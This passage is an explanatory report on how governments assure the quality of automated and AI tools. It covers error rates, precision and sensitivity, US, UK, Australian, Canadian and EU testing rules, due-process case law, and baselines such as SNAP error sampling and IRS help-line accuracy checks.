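# Quality Assurance for AI Systems in Government: What Evidence Justifies Confidence in an Automated Tool

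## What it means to trust an automated tool, and what quality assurance does

Quality assurance is planned, repeated checking that a tool's outputs, and the decisions people make with them, meet a stated standard. Public bodies need it because they use automated tools for much routine work, such as flagging doubtful benefit claims, summarising case files, answering questions from the public and advising officials. Some of these tools settle a matter by themselves, while others produce a flag, a score or a paragraph that an official acts on.

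Not all of this software is AI in the strict sense. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A program that applies a rule somebody wrote down infers very little, but it can still stop a family's income. Such programs are also common. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* reviews 200 examples from across government and finds long-standing rule-based systems, selective use of machine learning (software that derives its rules from past data) and limited use of systems that generate text. The sample is not representative. It may well undercount older tools, because officials suggested to the OECD that some have become too ordinary to report.

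### Kinds of tool, and what counts as an error

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes according to what officials, auditors and citizens can do with them. Three broad kinds are enough for counting errors: systems that apply fixed rules, systems that produce predictive scores and systems that generate text.

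In a fixed-rule tool, programmers turn policy into code. The benefit eligibility software in several US states works this way, including Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS. When the code departs from the policy, every case the faulty line affects comes out wrong in the same way. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute the state systems' failures mostly to such mistakes. But a rule can also match the policy word for word and still give wrong results when applied to people's actual circumstances. Their example is a rule that refuses benefits after six months' continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

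In 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, had problems with a simple rule for checking claims. The Home Office matched claimants against flight data and gave HMRC the names of those who appeared to have spent more than 12 weeks abroad, and HMRC asked them to prove that they still lived in the UK. But the passenger data record an intention to travel, so a cancelled trip can look like a departure. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and returned over the land border from Ireland looked as if they had never come back. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, describes both problems in its investigation *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

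Predictive scores are harder to mark as right or wrong. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, rates families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a statistical formula fitted to past child welfare records. If a high-scoring family never harms a child, that does not prove the tool wrong, just as a dry day does not disprove a 70% chance of rain. Once an agency picks a cut-off and treats the families above it differently, it can count the families the tool wrongly flags and those it misses. Experts can read the Allegheny formula and see which facts raise a score, but they cannot do this with a deep neural network, so testers have to judge it by its behaviour.

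Generated text can fail in more ways than a score can. New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched to guide business owners through local rules, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. A lawyer can spot a false statement like that one, but an omission is harder to spot because the reader has to check the original. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the cases. Specialists reviewed every summary before its use in the pilot and judged 9% inaccurate or incomplete, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page.

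A text can also read well but rest on bad sources. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports on a government-funded service that answered questions about the EU ahead of a national referendum. Experts checked a set of answers that drew on the open web and objected to a source in over a third of them, nearly always because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. The answers were fluent and on topic, so a reader could not tell from their quality whether the sources were good.

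Some newer tools, known as agents, not only write text but also query records and call on other systems over a series of steps. Estonia is upgrading its Bürokratt chatbot to work this way. An agent can take a wrong step even when everything it writes is correct, so testers also need to know whether a person can stop it in time. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for UK public bodies, includes human override among the things to test.

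### Accuracy, trust and warranted trust

Discussions of "trustworthy AI" often confuse three separate questions: whether a tool gets things right, whether people trust it, and whether they have good reason to trust it.

A tool's accuracy is how often its output matches the reference answer, the one the scorer treats as correct, on a given set of cases. Trust is a caseworker's or claimant's willingness to depend on the tool when a mistake would have consequences. Either can be high while the other is low. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) uses the standard terms over-reliance, for trusting a tool more than it deserves, and under-reliance, for trusting it less than it deserves.

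Trust in a tool is warranted when it is based on evidence that the tool does its job and would change if that evidence changed. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a question of what causes the trust. Suppose a well-funded developer builds a good model and gives it an attractive interface. A user who trusts the product because of the interface will still trust it after somebody breaks the model. Trust can therefore be unwarranted even while the tool works well, because the user has no way of noticing when it stops working.

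The asylum pilot measured both accuracy and trust. Specialists removed the 9% of summaries that were faulty, and officials worked with the rest, but 23% of those officials said they were not fully confident in them. They may have noticed faults that the specialists missed, or they may have doubted sound summaries. A confidence survey can't show which, and unanimous confidence would have been no better as evidence about the summaries.

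### A claim narrow enough to check

Nobody can test the statement "We trust the system." Jacovi and colleagues argue that any talk of trust in AI should name a "contract", meaning the particular behaviour the user is counting on. *Trust in AI* (2022) points out that a model can be very trustworthy on one contract and not on others. For a public body, the contract covers the tool, its task, the cases it handles, the staff who use it and its error rate. If any of these changes, the old evidence may no longer apply.

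An accuracy figure for an automated tool applies to a model version with a particular prompt and settings, so naming the model alone is not enough. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. Yorke compared eight reasonable set-ups, which differed in such things as whether the prompt included worked examples. Agreement with human coders ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different topics under different set-ups. Even when Yorke ran one unchanged set-up five times, about 5% of the questions changed topic at least once. The study covers one task and one ageing model, and the human labels are judgements too, so these percentages may not carry over to other tools.

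Both the staff and the cases changed between HMRC's 2024 pilot and the rollout. In the pilot, experienced compliance staff first checked payroll records and removed people who evidently still worked in the UK. Those staff were not available for the rollout, so HMRC used temporary staff and moved the check to the end of the process because it thought the check was too complicated for them. The matching also went back five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The National Audit Office estimates that HMRC confirmed 54% of the matches it investigated as ineligible in the pilot and 38% in the rollout. The auditors warn that the two stages are hard to compare, and HMRC attributes the fall to its decision, partway through the rollout, to let people confirm their eligibility by phone. Whatever the explanation, the pilot's figure came from a different process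 from the one HMRC used in the rollout.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes validating a claim from testing against independent criteria. Validation checks whether a system performs as claimed within its stated limits, which suits a yes-or-no answer. Independent criteria might include whether the outputs discriminate unlawfully, regardless of what the supplier has promised. An agency needs both, because a tool can meet a supplier's modest claim and still be useless for the job.

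Yorke proposes that agencies keep a short assurance record stating the tool's intended use, its version and configuration, which cases the test included and left out, the results, the rule for sending outputs to human review, and who is responsible. The record would also list anything that nobody has tested. Yorke has not studied whether such records improve anything, but an agency that cannot fill one in does not yet have a claim that others can check.

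### Why government is a special case

A public body loses no customers when its tool performs badly, because people cannot go elsewhere for a service such as Child Benefit. It has to look for the warning that a business would find in its sales figures, and complaints are a poor substitute for those figures. HMRC told the auditors that complaints and compensation over the travel-data exercise had stayed low, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people. Yet in 59% of the rollout cases HMRC either confirmed that the claimant was eligible or dropped the case on payroll evidence, and its staff handled more than 22,500 calls.

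Errors can also take away income or legal status. HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry and left the claimants to prove their case. Those who had travelled to European Economic Area countries, probably the majority, received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. Some told the press about suddenly losing income. In the asylum system, a summary that leaves out an episode of persecution could affect whether someone can stay in the country.

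Administrative law in most democracies requires officials to explain consequential decisions to the people they affect, as Rystrøm and colleagues note, so that those people can contest them. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of AI systems, ties legitimacy in fields such as immigration and social services to people's ability to understand such decisions, contest them and seek redress. An agency can't meet this duty by citing a tool's accuracy. Even if the tool is right nine times in ten, that doesn't explain why a particular claimant was refused, and the tool may be wrong about that claimant. Asking a chatbot to explain its answer isn't enough either, because the explanation it generates may not match the process that produced the answer.

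Doing without the tool also carries risks. HMRC estimated overpayments of Child Benefit from fraud and error at £270 million in 2024–25, 2% of spending on the benefit, and its older methods did not reliably find claimants who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC should not let the episode deter it from trying new approaches. Staff working by hand make mistakes too, and the tool's mistakes should be compared with theirs.

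### An example: 100,000 benefit claims

A hypothetical agency handles 100,000 benefit claims a year, of which 5,000 contain a payment error. A tool flags 80% of the claims with errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. Each claim falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it contains an error and whether the tool flags it.

| | Claim contains an error (5,000 claims) | Claim is correct (95,000 claims) |
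|---|---|---|
| **Tool flags the claim** | Rightly flagged: 80% of the 5,000 | False positive: 10% of the 95,000 |
| **Tool does not flag it** | False negative: the other 20% of the 5,000 | Rightly left alone: the other 90% of the 95,000 |

A false positive is a case the tool flags by mistake. Here, a family whose claim was correct might have to answer letters about it, perhaps while going without its money. A false negative is a case the tool should have flagged but did not, so the wrong payment continues.

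The base rate is the share of all cases that have the feature the tool looks for, which in this example is 5,000 in 100,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of those 5,000 cases that the tool flags, here 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the feature.

Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is calculated from the left-hand column of the table (claims with an error), while precision is calculated from the top row (flagged claims), which includes claims from both columns. There are nineteen correct claims for every one with an error, so even a modest rate of wrong flags puts many correct claims in the top row. A manager who hears that a tool has 80% sensitivity may wrongly think that four in five flagged claims contain an error. HMRC's 54% and 38% are similar to precision. They do not measure sensitivity, because HMRC investigated only the people the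 matching picked out and so did not count any emigrants it missed.

### The order of work

An agency starts with the rules, which set out what it has to show and for which uses. Next it records a baseline, usually the performance of staff working without the tool. It has to do this before everyone starts using the tool, while there are still staff to measure. An accuracy test compares the tool's outputs with reference answers on past cases, where mistakes do no harm. A trial then puts the tool into real work alongside a control group of staff or cases that go without it over the same period. The agency also checks whether human reviewers catch the tool's mistakes, because review is no safeguard if officials approve everything. After adoption, it monitors for drift, a change in performance over time because the cases, the rules or the model have changed.

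The last step is an independent check. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, built a framework around governance, data, performance and monitoring. In the foreword to *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), GAO asks how anyone can know that AI is doing its job properly without an independent way to verify it.

How much quality assurance a tool needs depends on how seriously it can affect people. The UK testing framework accepts lighter checks for an assistant that corrects typos, but recommends exhaustive testing and possibly an external audit before deploying systems that make legal determinations about individuals. If the tool, the staff or the cases change, the agency has to go back to an earlier step. In May 2025, HMRC decided at a staff workshop, without a formal risk assessment, to move its payroll check. It began suspending payments under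 the new process that August.

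## What official rules require agencies to show

The testing requirements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and the European Union set out steps to carry out and records to keep, but leave the acceptable error rate to the agency or its supplier. This is reasonable because the acceptable rate depends on how the tool is used. Wrongly flagging 10% of correct claims might be tolerable if a flag only prompts a clerk to take a second look, but not if it stops the payment. But an agency can complete every required step and still run a poor tool.

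### The US federal minimum

The main US federal rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo usually called M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies spend and manage, issued it on 3 April 2025 to replace a Biden administration memo. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) compares the two memos and finds that OMB kept much of the testing regime and merged the old categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one, "high-impact AI". A companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, adds plans for checking suppliers' performance under contract.

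AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, including their access to public services. This holds even when an official makes the final decision. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, such as deciding who can receive or keep a benefit, detecting fraud against public services and preparing risk assessments of asylum seekers. An official who thinks a tool in one of these categories is not high-impact has to tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency has to publish a summary of the reasons.

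The memo does not cover software that only follows rules people have written, which is a large gap. If a US agency ran a check like HMRC's travel-data check, the memo would probably not cover it, even though fraud detection is on the presumed list.

For high-impact AI, agencies must carry out seven minimum practices:

1. Test the tool before deployment, in a way that reflects the outcomes they expect in real use. An agency that cannot see the supplier's code, model or data must find another method, such as sending queries to the service and examining the answers.
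2. Complete an impact assessment. It covers the tool's purpose and expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs and the schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the tool reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the tool in use, through testing and periodic human review "where feasible", to catch harmful effects and changes in the system, its data or its setting.
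4. Train the staff who operate the tool, and assess whether they can interpret its output and act on it properly.
5. Provide human oversight suited to the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. Let users and the public comment on the tool, where appropriate, and take their comments into account.

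The impact assessment comes closest to requiring evidence that the tool is an improvement, because the agency has to compare the tool with what staff already do. But OMB accepts "qualitative analysis" in place of metrics, so a few paragraphs of argument might be enough. The independent reviewer works at the same agency and cannot block the tool, only send comments to the official who decides whether to accept the risk.

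Agencies have two separate duties to stop using AI tools. If an agency has not applied the minimum practices to a high-impact tool, it must safely discontinue the tool. An agency must also have a plan to discontinue a tool that is "not performing at an appropriate level", and must stop using the tool if the agency cannot properly reduce the risks. Poor performance is much harder to establish than missing paperwork, because OMB does not define an appropriate level and an agency that never chose one has nothing to measure the tool against.

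The practices also have two exceptions. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it, although the agency should still apply the practices where it can and let people opt out when possible. OMB sets no maximum number of cases or months for a pilot. For tools already in full use, the chief AI officer can waive a practice after a written assessment finds that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision and must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary with its justification.

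### What happened on 3 April 2026

Agencies had a year to put the practices in place. Around the deadline, FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, contacted 28 agencies and looked at their published lists of AI uses. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes where agencies stood in April 2026, and some may have caught up since.

The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 90 high-impact uses in operation, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and filled in all nine compliance fields for them. It also retired four other tools or moved them back to a pre-deployment stage, which is how the duty to stop ought to work. Completed fields are still weak evidence about the tools themselves, because they record only that the department says it took certain steps. They don't show how often a colonoscopy tool misses something.

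NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's own inventory showed that it was still developing the monitoring protocols and had not completed the independent review. If the tool was in use without a waiver or a pilot exemption, NASA should have switched it off. The State Department retired one of its three high-impact tools, and its inventory had no information about an appeal process for the other two. The Environmental Protection Agency had deployed one high-impact tool that did not yet meet all the requirements.

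The Department of Energy instead reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, so the minimum practices no longer applied to them. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These decisions may well be right, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But reclassifying a tool is also much less work than testing it, and outsiders can tell which consideration motivated an agency only by reading its reasons. Energy did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

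Energy also issued one of the few waivers, which exempted a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. This is odd because Energy had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver.

The Department of Labor reported full compliance and a single high-impact tool, which removes personal information from documents. It told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued any tools that did not comply. The General Services Administration had terminated no tools for non-compliance, but its inventory did not sort them by risk, so outsiders could not check whether it should have terminated any.

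Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories. The missing information matters most for Homeland Security, whose agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match them against a biometric database. The department may have tested the app thoroughly, but the public had no updated record to show it. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, did not accept that as an excuse. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, noted that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

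OMB can demand reports from agencies, but its memo sets no penalty for missing the deadline. On this evidence, the public can learn from the inventories which agencies claim to have done the work, but the inventories are much less useful for judging whether a particular tool is any good.

### How other governments differ

Testers from across government wrote Britain's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, which the Central Digital and Data Office's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) presents as a shared baseline that any department can adapt. The approach has no legal force of its own. Unlike the US memo, it covers rule-based software. It includes advice to test each rule at its boundary, for example with an income of exactly £20,000 where that is the limit.

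The British framework is also the clearest about error rates. At the planning stage, a team writes down its targets, including the "maximum acceptable error rate", and later tests the tool against them. Setting targets first is important because a team that has already seen the results can easily persuade itself that the tool's score is good enough. The testing phase usually ends with a recommendation on whether to deploy. The framework's percentages, such as a 90% accuracy target, are only illustrations, and a department could choose a very low target or ignore the framework.

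Australia makes a similar step compulsory. Under *Statement 27*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, agencies must test a system's performance against metrics they defined in advance, and the tests must cover fairness and bias. They must also test whether people can control the system, whether its intended audience can understand its outputs and whether it logs errors and changes. A person must check the design of the tests, which is sensible because a faulty test can pass a faulty tool. The agency still chooses the metrics, and the statement sets no pass mark.

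Canada puts more weight on publication. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) covers any system, tool or statistical model that a federal institution uses to make an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that this includes partly automated decisions. Under the text that took effect in April 2023, a department had to publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before launch, test the data and model for unintended bias, and check outcomes on a regular schedule. Once the system was running, the department also had to publish information on how effective and efficient it was, but the main text set no error rate.

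For projects at impact level 2 or higher, qualified experts must also review the system. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department must publish their review, or a plain-language summary, before launch. This is more useful to outsiders than a completed field in an inventory. The directive also reserved the government's right to test suppliers' proprietary software and to let outside parties audit it. Buyers do not always have such a right. *The Law of Evaluation* describes an American law school that nearly signed an AI licence forbidding any "test or review" of the product. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger testing and monitoring among the changes.

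The EU's AI Act makes the supplier of a system mainly responsible for its accuracy. Under Article 15, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout their life, and the supplier must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. A declared level gives an agency a specific claim to check on its own cases, but it doesn't show whether that level is good enough. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, treats whether the accuracy thresholds are suitable as a question that depends on context and has no simple yes-or-no answer.

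None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as benefit eligibility. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency could run an older tool for more than three years from now before Article 15 applies to it.

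Lawmakers cited the lateness of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Suppliers who follow the official standards can presume they comply with the matching parts of the Act. Without the standards, they have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" accuracy means. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

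The same amendment should make it easier to test whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently, which an agency cannot do without a lawful way to use data on ethnicity. The European Union already allowed suppliers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. It has now extended that permission to organisations that use those systems, and to suppliers and users of other AI.

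### Does US law already require evaluation?

M-25-21 covers only federal agencies, but states run unemployment insurance and food assistance. OMB notes that the memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant would struggle to sue an agency just for skipping its tests. Some states have their own guidance. New York, for instance, calls it unacceptable to use AI without thorough testing for accuracy. But in *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) find that state guidance is often less comprehensive than federal guidance. They argue that the Constitution and ordinary administrative law require agencies to evaluate their tools regardless of such guidance.

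The constitutional argument starts from the rule that government may not take a person's property without due process of law. The Supreme Court applied this to welfare benefits in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it set out what a court should weigh when deciding how much procedure the government owes someone:

- the private interest at stake, such as a family's income;
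- the "risk of an erroneous deprivation" under the current procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Ho and colleagues base their argument on the risk of error, and nobody can weigh a risk without knowing roughly how large it is. Suppose the hypothetical agency with 100,000 claims stopped payment on every claim its tool flagged. It would cut off 10% of the people whose claims were correct, at least until somebody corrected the mistake. The agency could give a court that figure, and perhaps the equivalent figure for its staff, only if it had tested the tool. Ho and colleagues conclude that meaningful balancing is impossible without such evidence. They also draw on the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued in 1974 for treating due process partly as a matter of management and quality assurance. Appeals probably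 do little to improve the system's overall accuracy.

Cost is a weaker objection to testing than it might seem. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, began making test calls in 1988 to measure whether its telephone help line gave correct answers. It still makes them, and reported 90.4% accuracy for 2023. When the agency tested software to guide its phone staff, early results suggested that accuracy improved by 21%, but auditors found that the trial did not account for whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused further money until the agency did more testing.

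A harder problem is that an unknown risk is not necessarily a high one. A judge faced with an untested tool could order a sample of its decisions and might find that it makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced. The human record can be poor: in 2023, states mishandled nearly half of their food assistance denials or failed to give adequate notice. For Ho and colleagues' full argument to succeed, a court would have to hold that failing to measure the risk is itself a violation, whatever the measurement would have shown. It would also have to accept that testing a whole system is the kind of safeguard *Mathews* covers, although judges normally apply the *Mathews* test to the facts of a single case. Finally, it would have to attribute the loss to the tool, even if the person lost the money only after later notices and a chance to appeal.

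Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system, MiDAS, to accuse nearly 40,000 people of fraud, with an error rate of 93%. Some of them sued, and their due process claims survived an early motion to dismiss. But they could not proceed as a class because their losses differed too much, which left four plaintiffs. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that the agency's supervisors were immune because they had not broken clearly established law. In the court's view, MiDAS's internal fraud findings had not deprived anyone of property. The losses came months or years later, after notices and several levels of appeal. The ruling shows that a court can decide such a case largely on the wording and timing of letters, but it does not make the system lawful.

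A related Michigan state case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, looks more helpful. Ho and colleagues read it as a finding that the agency's untested automated decisions violated the state constitution. Their reading needs some caution, because they credit the ruling to the state's Court of Appeals but cite a 2022 decision of its Supreme Court. They also concede that the leading benefit cases have "stopped short of establishing system-level mandates". Even if their reading is right, the agency had also intercepted the lead plaintiff's tax refund and garnished his wages. A claimant who could show only that an agency had skipped its evaluation would have a much weaker case.

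The nearest thing to a court-ordered evaluation is *Holmes v. Knodell* (2024), which did not involve AI. Missouri required food assistance applicants to complete an interview but had so few staff that many could not get one, and it then denied their claims. A federal district court ordered monitoring of the agency's performance, including how promptly it answered calls and offered interviews. A court can therefore make an agency measure how its system works, but this order came after applicants had been harmed. Ho and colleagues want agencies to measure performance before harm occurs.

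Their other main argument relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside federal agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious"; states have similar laws. A decision fails this test if the agency entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem or cannot connect the facts it found with the choice it made. An agency that bought a fraud detector without asking how often it was wrong would look vulnerable. This may be the easier case to win, since a judge would only have to find that the agency reasoned badly. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that courts generally hesitate to order evaluations, although they will overturn a decision when an agency has ignored relevant studies. The Supreme Court also held in 1978 that judges cannot require more procedures for making rules than the Act does.

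Ho and colleagues also take seriously the objection that it is unfair to make agencies evaluate AI but not the human service it replaces, since this gives them a reason to keep a bad human service. Few state agencies know how well their phone lines work, for example. In 2021, outside researchers made 2,000 calls and found that under 40% of calls to unemployment offices reached a person. Ho and colleagues would therefore match the depth of testing to the stakes, put more weight on checks during use than on paperwork beforehand, and exempt small pilots with good fallback arrangements. They would also let an agency that has never measured its staff's accuracy start doing so when it introduces the tool. This is practical, but it works only if some staff keep working without the tool long enough for the agency to measure their accuracy.

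## Choosing a baseline and establishing the correct answers

A tool that decides 90% of claims correctly is better than staff who decide 80% correctly, but worse than staff who decide 97% correctly. To find out whether a tool is an improvement, an agency has to choose a baseline and score both the tool and the baseline against reference answers. Many agencies have never measured their staff's accuracy, and some have measured it in a way that rules out a fair comparison.

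### What to compare the tool with

The strictest baseline is perfection. It makes sense from the claimant's point of view, since the law entitles each person to the right decision, not just a good chance of one. But human staff would fail this test too, so an agency can't use it to decide whether to adopt a tool.

Past staff performance is the cheapest human baseline because the records may already exist. But new rules, a surge in claims or the loss of experienced staff can change the error rate at the same time as the tool is introduced, and in a Colorado trial, a comparison with past performance turned out to be misleading. Comparing the tool with staff who work without it over the same period avoids most of this problem because such changes affect both groups. It costs more because some staff have to keep working the old way and somebody has to check their work.

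A fair comparison also requires the tool and the staff to handle the same kinds of case. Georgia used a software robot to help with food assistance renewals, and the error rate in the robot's cases was less than a quarter of the rate in the full sample. Ho and colleagues call the effect murky because the robot generally got the simpler cases, where staff would presumably have made fewer mistakes too.

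A simple rule is easy to overlook as a baseline. In the hypothetical agency where 5% of claims contain an error, a tool that never flags anything is right about 95% of the claims. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a state that considered having experienced staff re-check some cases before paying benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food assistance programme. The state projected that picking those cases by three simple rules would cut its payment error rate by about 25%. A machine-learning model that picked the cases would have to beat that figure to justify its cost.

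When a tool replaces other software, the obvious baseline is the previous system, since the agency would otherwise keep using it. But if the old system was bad enough, almost any replacement will perform better.

A supplier may instead offer a score on a public benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Ho and colleagues' *The Law of Evaluation* lists several reasons for caution, including that the model may have seen the test questions in training and that a bar exam is only a rough proxy for legal reasoning. A benchmark score also doesn't show how the agency's own staff would have done.

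For most tools that support casework, the baseline that matters most is how well staff do the work now. A simple rule is also useful as a second baseline, to check that the tool performs well enough to justify its added complexity.

### Why the human error rate is often missing

During the pandemic, Wisconsin's unemployment agency built up a backlog of 770,000 claims. It worked with Google to train a model on past decisions. When a claim was on hold because nobody could verify eligibility immediately, the model either lifted the hold, so the state paid, or left the claim for a person to review. A senior official later said the AI "made no mistakes".

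The state's auditors, however, found that the tool's projected error rate ranged from 5.5% to 26.8% from week to week over six months, and that the agency had relied on its initial testing instead of monitoring the model's accuracy. Ho and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear how the tool compares with staff. The US Department of Labor's quality measure for unemployment decisions showed higher failure rates, of 29% to 33%, but it also counts procedural faults such as an inadequate explanation.

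Another problem with Wisconsin's test is that the agency calculated the error rate by comparing the model's predictions with how staff had resolved each hold. The test therefore counted the model as correct when it approved a claim that staff had wrongly approved, and as wrong when it approved a claim that staff had wrongly refused. An agency that uses staff decisions as the reference answers cannot also use staff as the baseline, because the staff will score 100% by definition. It has to get somebody else to work out the right answers, then score both the staff and the model against them.

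Establishing the correct answers takes skilled people away from a backlog, which is probably the main reason agencies seldom do it. Appeals provide some answers without that extra work, but they reveal only the mistakes that somebody contests. A claimant who gets too much money is unlikely to appeal, and one who gets a confusing refusal may give up.

### Food assistance: checking a random sample

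SNAP has one of the most thorough programmes for measuring human accuracy. Each month, every state draws a random sample of households that receive benefits. As Chohlas-Wood explains, state auditors then re-examine the case file, interview the household again and collect new information about its circumstances. They work out what the household should have received and compare that amount with the payment.

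Small differences don't count as errors. In fiscal year 2024 the tolerance was $56, so if a household was due $200, a payment of $250 counted as correct and a payment of $260 as an error. The payment error rate is the total of overpayments and underpayments as a percentage of all benefits paid, so an underpayment to one household does not cancel an overpayment to another. Because the rate is a share of dollars, not cases, it can't serve directly as a baseline for a tool scored case by case.

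The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees the programme, reported a national rate of 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, for fiscal year 2025 (USDA, 2026). The rate for 2024 was 10.93%, and USDA (2025) noted that the rate does not measure fraud. Much of the error may be honest confusion by caseworkers or claimants.

The federal government has historically paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but under a 2025 budget law, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost, in most cases from October 2027. Only ten states were below 6% in 2025, including Nebraska at 5.9%, according to *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025*, a notice from the state's health and human services department (Nebraska DHHS). Because the rate comes from a sample, it can easily be a tenth of a point too high or too low by chance, and the American Public Human Services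 Association (APHSA, 2026) cautions that these rates can fluctuate significantly. The reviewers also work for the state that will have to pay if they find too many errors, which makes outside checks on their scoring more important.

The payment error rate doesn't count families whom the state wrongly turned away, because its sample contains only households that receive benefits. A separate federal measure covers those families, and by that measure, nearly half of refusals in 2023 were faulty. A state that bought a tool to lower its payment error rate could succeed partly by refusing more eligible people, and it would notice only if it checked the separate measure.

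### The IRS help line

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began measuring the accuracy of its telephone help line only after the GAO, Congress's auditors, had done so. In 1978, a congressional committee asked the GAO to find out whether callers were getting correct answers. In a small sample, 87% of the answers were correct, but the figure was 79% for questions hard enough to go to a specialist.

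The GAO repeated the exercise over the next decade, and the IRS often objected to the survey's design. The auditors maintained that their questions were reasonable but admitted that "no one knows what constitutes a representative set". The dispute led the IRS to begin making test calls in 1988, and a year later the GAO found them reliable. Ho and colleagues treat the quarrel as productive, and it does seem to have been, because the IRS got a measure that both sides accepted.

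With a test call, the reviewer knows the correct answer before calling. But the reviewer has made up the question, and real taxpayers may ask harder or vaguer ones. Ho and colleagues describe the 1988 system as still in place, but the manual that IRS reviewers have used since October 2023, *Embedded Quality (EQ) Program for Accounts Management, Campus Collection, Campus Examination*, describes sampling taxpayers' calls. The IRS draws separate samples for different kinds of call, such as general tax law questions, questions about an account and calls in Spanish. It weights some of these samples so that they can represent the full mix of calls.

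Reviewers separately score customer accuracy, regulatory accuracy, procedural accuracy, professionalism and timeliness. Each score is the percentage of applicable items that the employee got right. Customer accuracy covers only whether the taxpayer received the correct answer or resolution. If an employee breaks an internal rule but still gives the right answer, the error counts under procedural accuracy. Wisconsin's comparison needed a similar distinction. The manual also has a formal procedure for disputing a reviewer's finding, which should reveal some of the reviewers' mistakes.

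By the IRS's figure, its phone line answered 90.4% of tax law questions correctly in 2023. A chatbot for taxpayers would have to exceed that rate on similar questions to improve on the phone line.

### Canada's test calls

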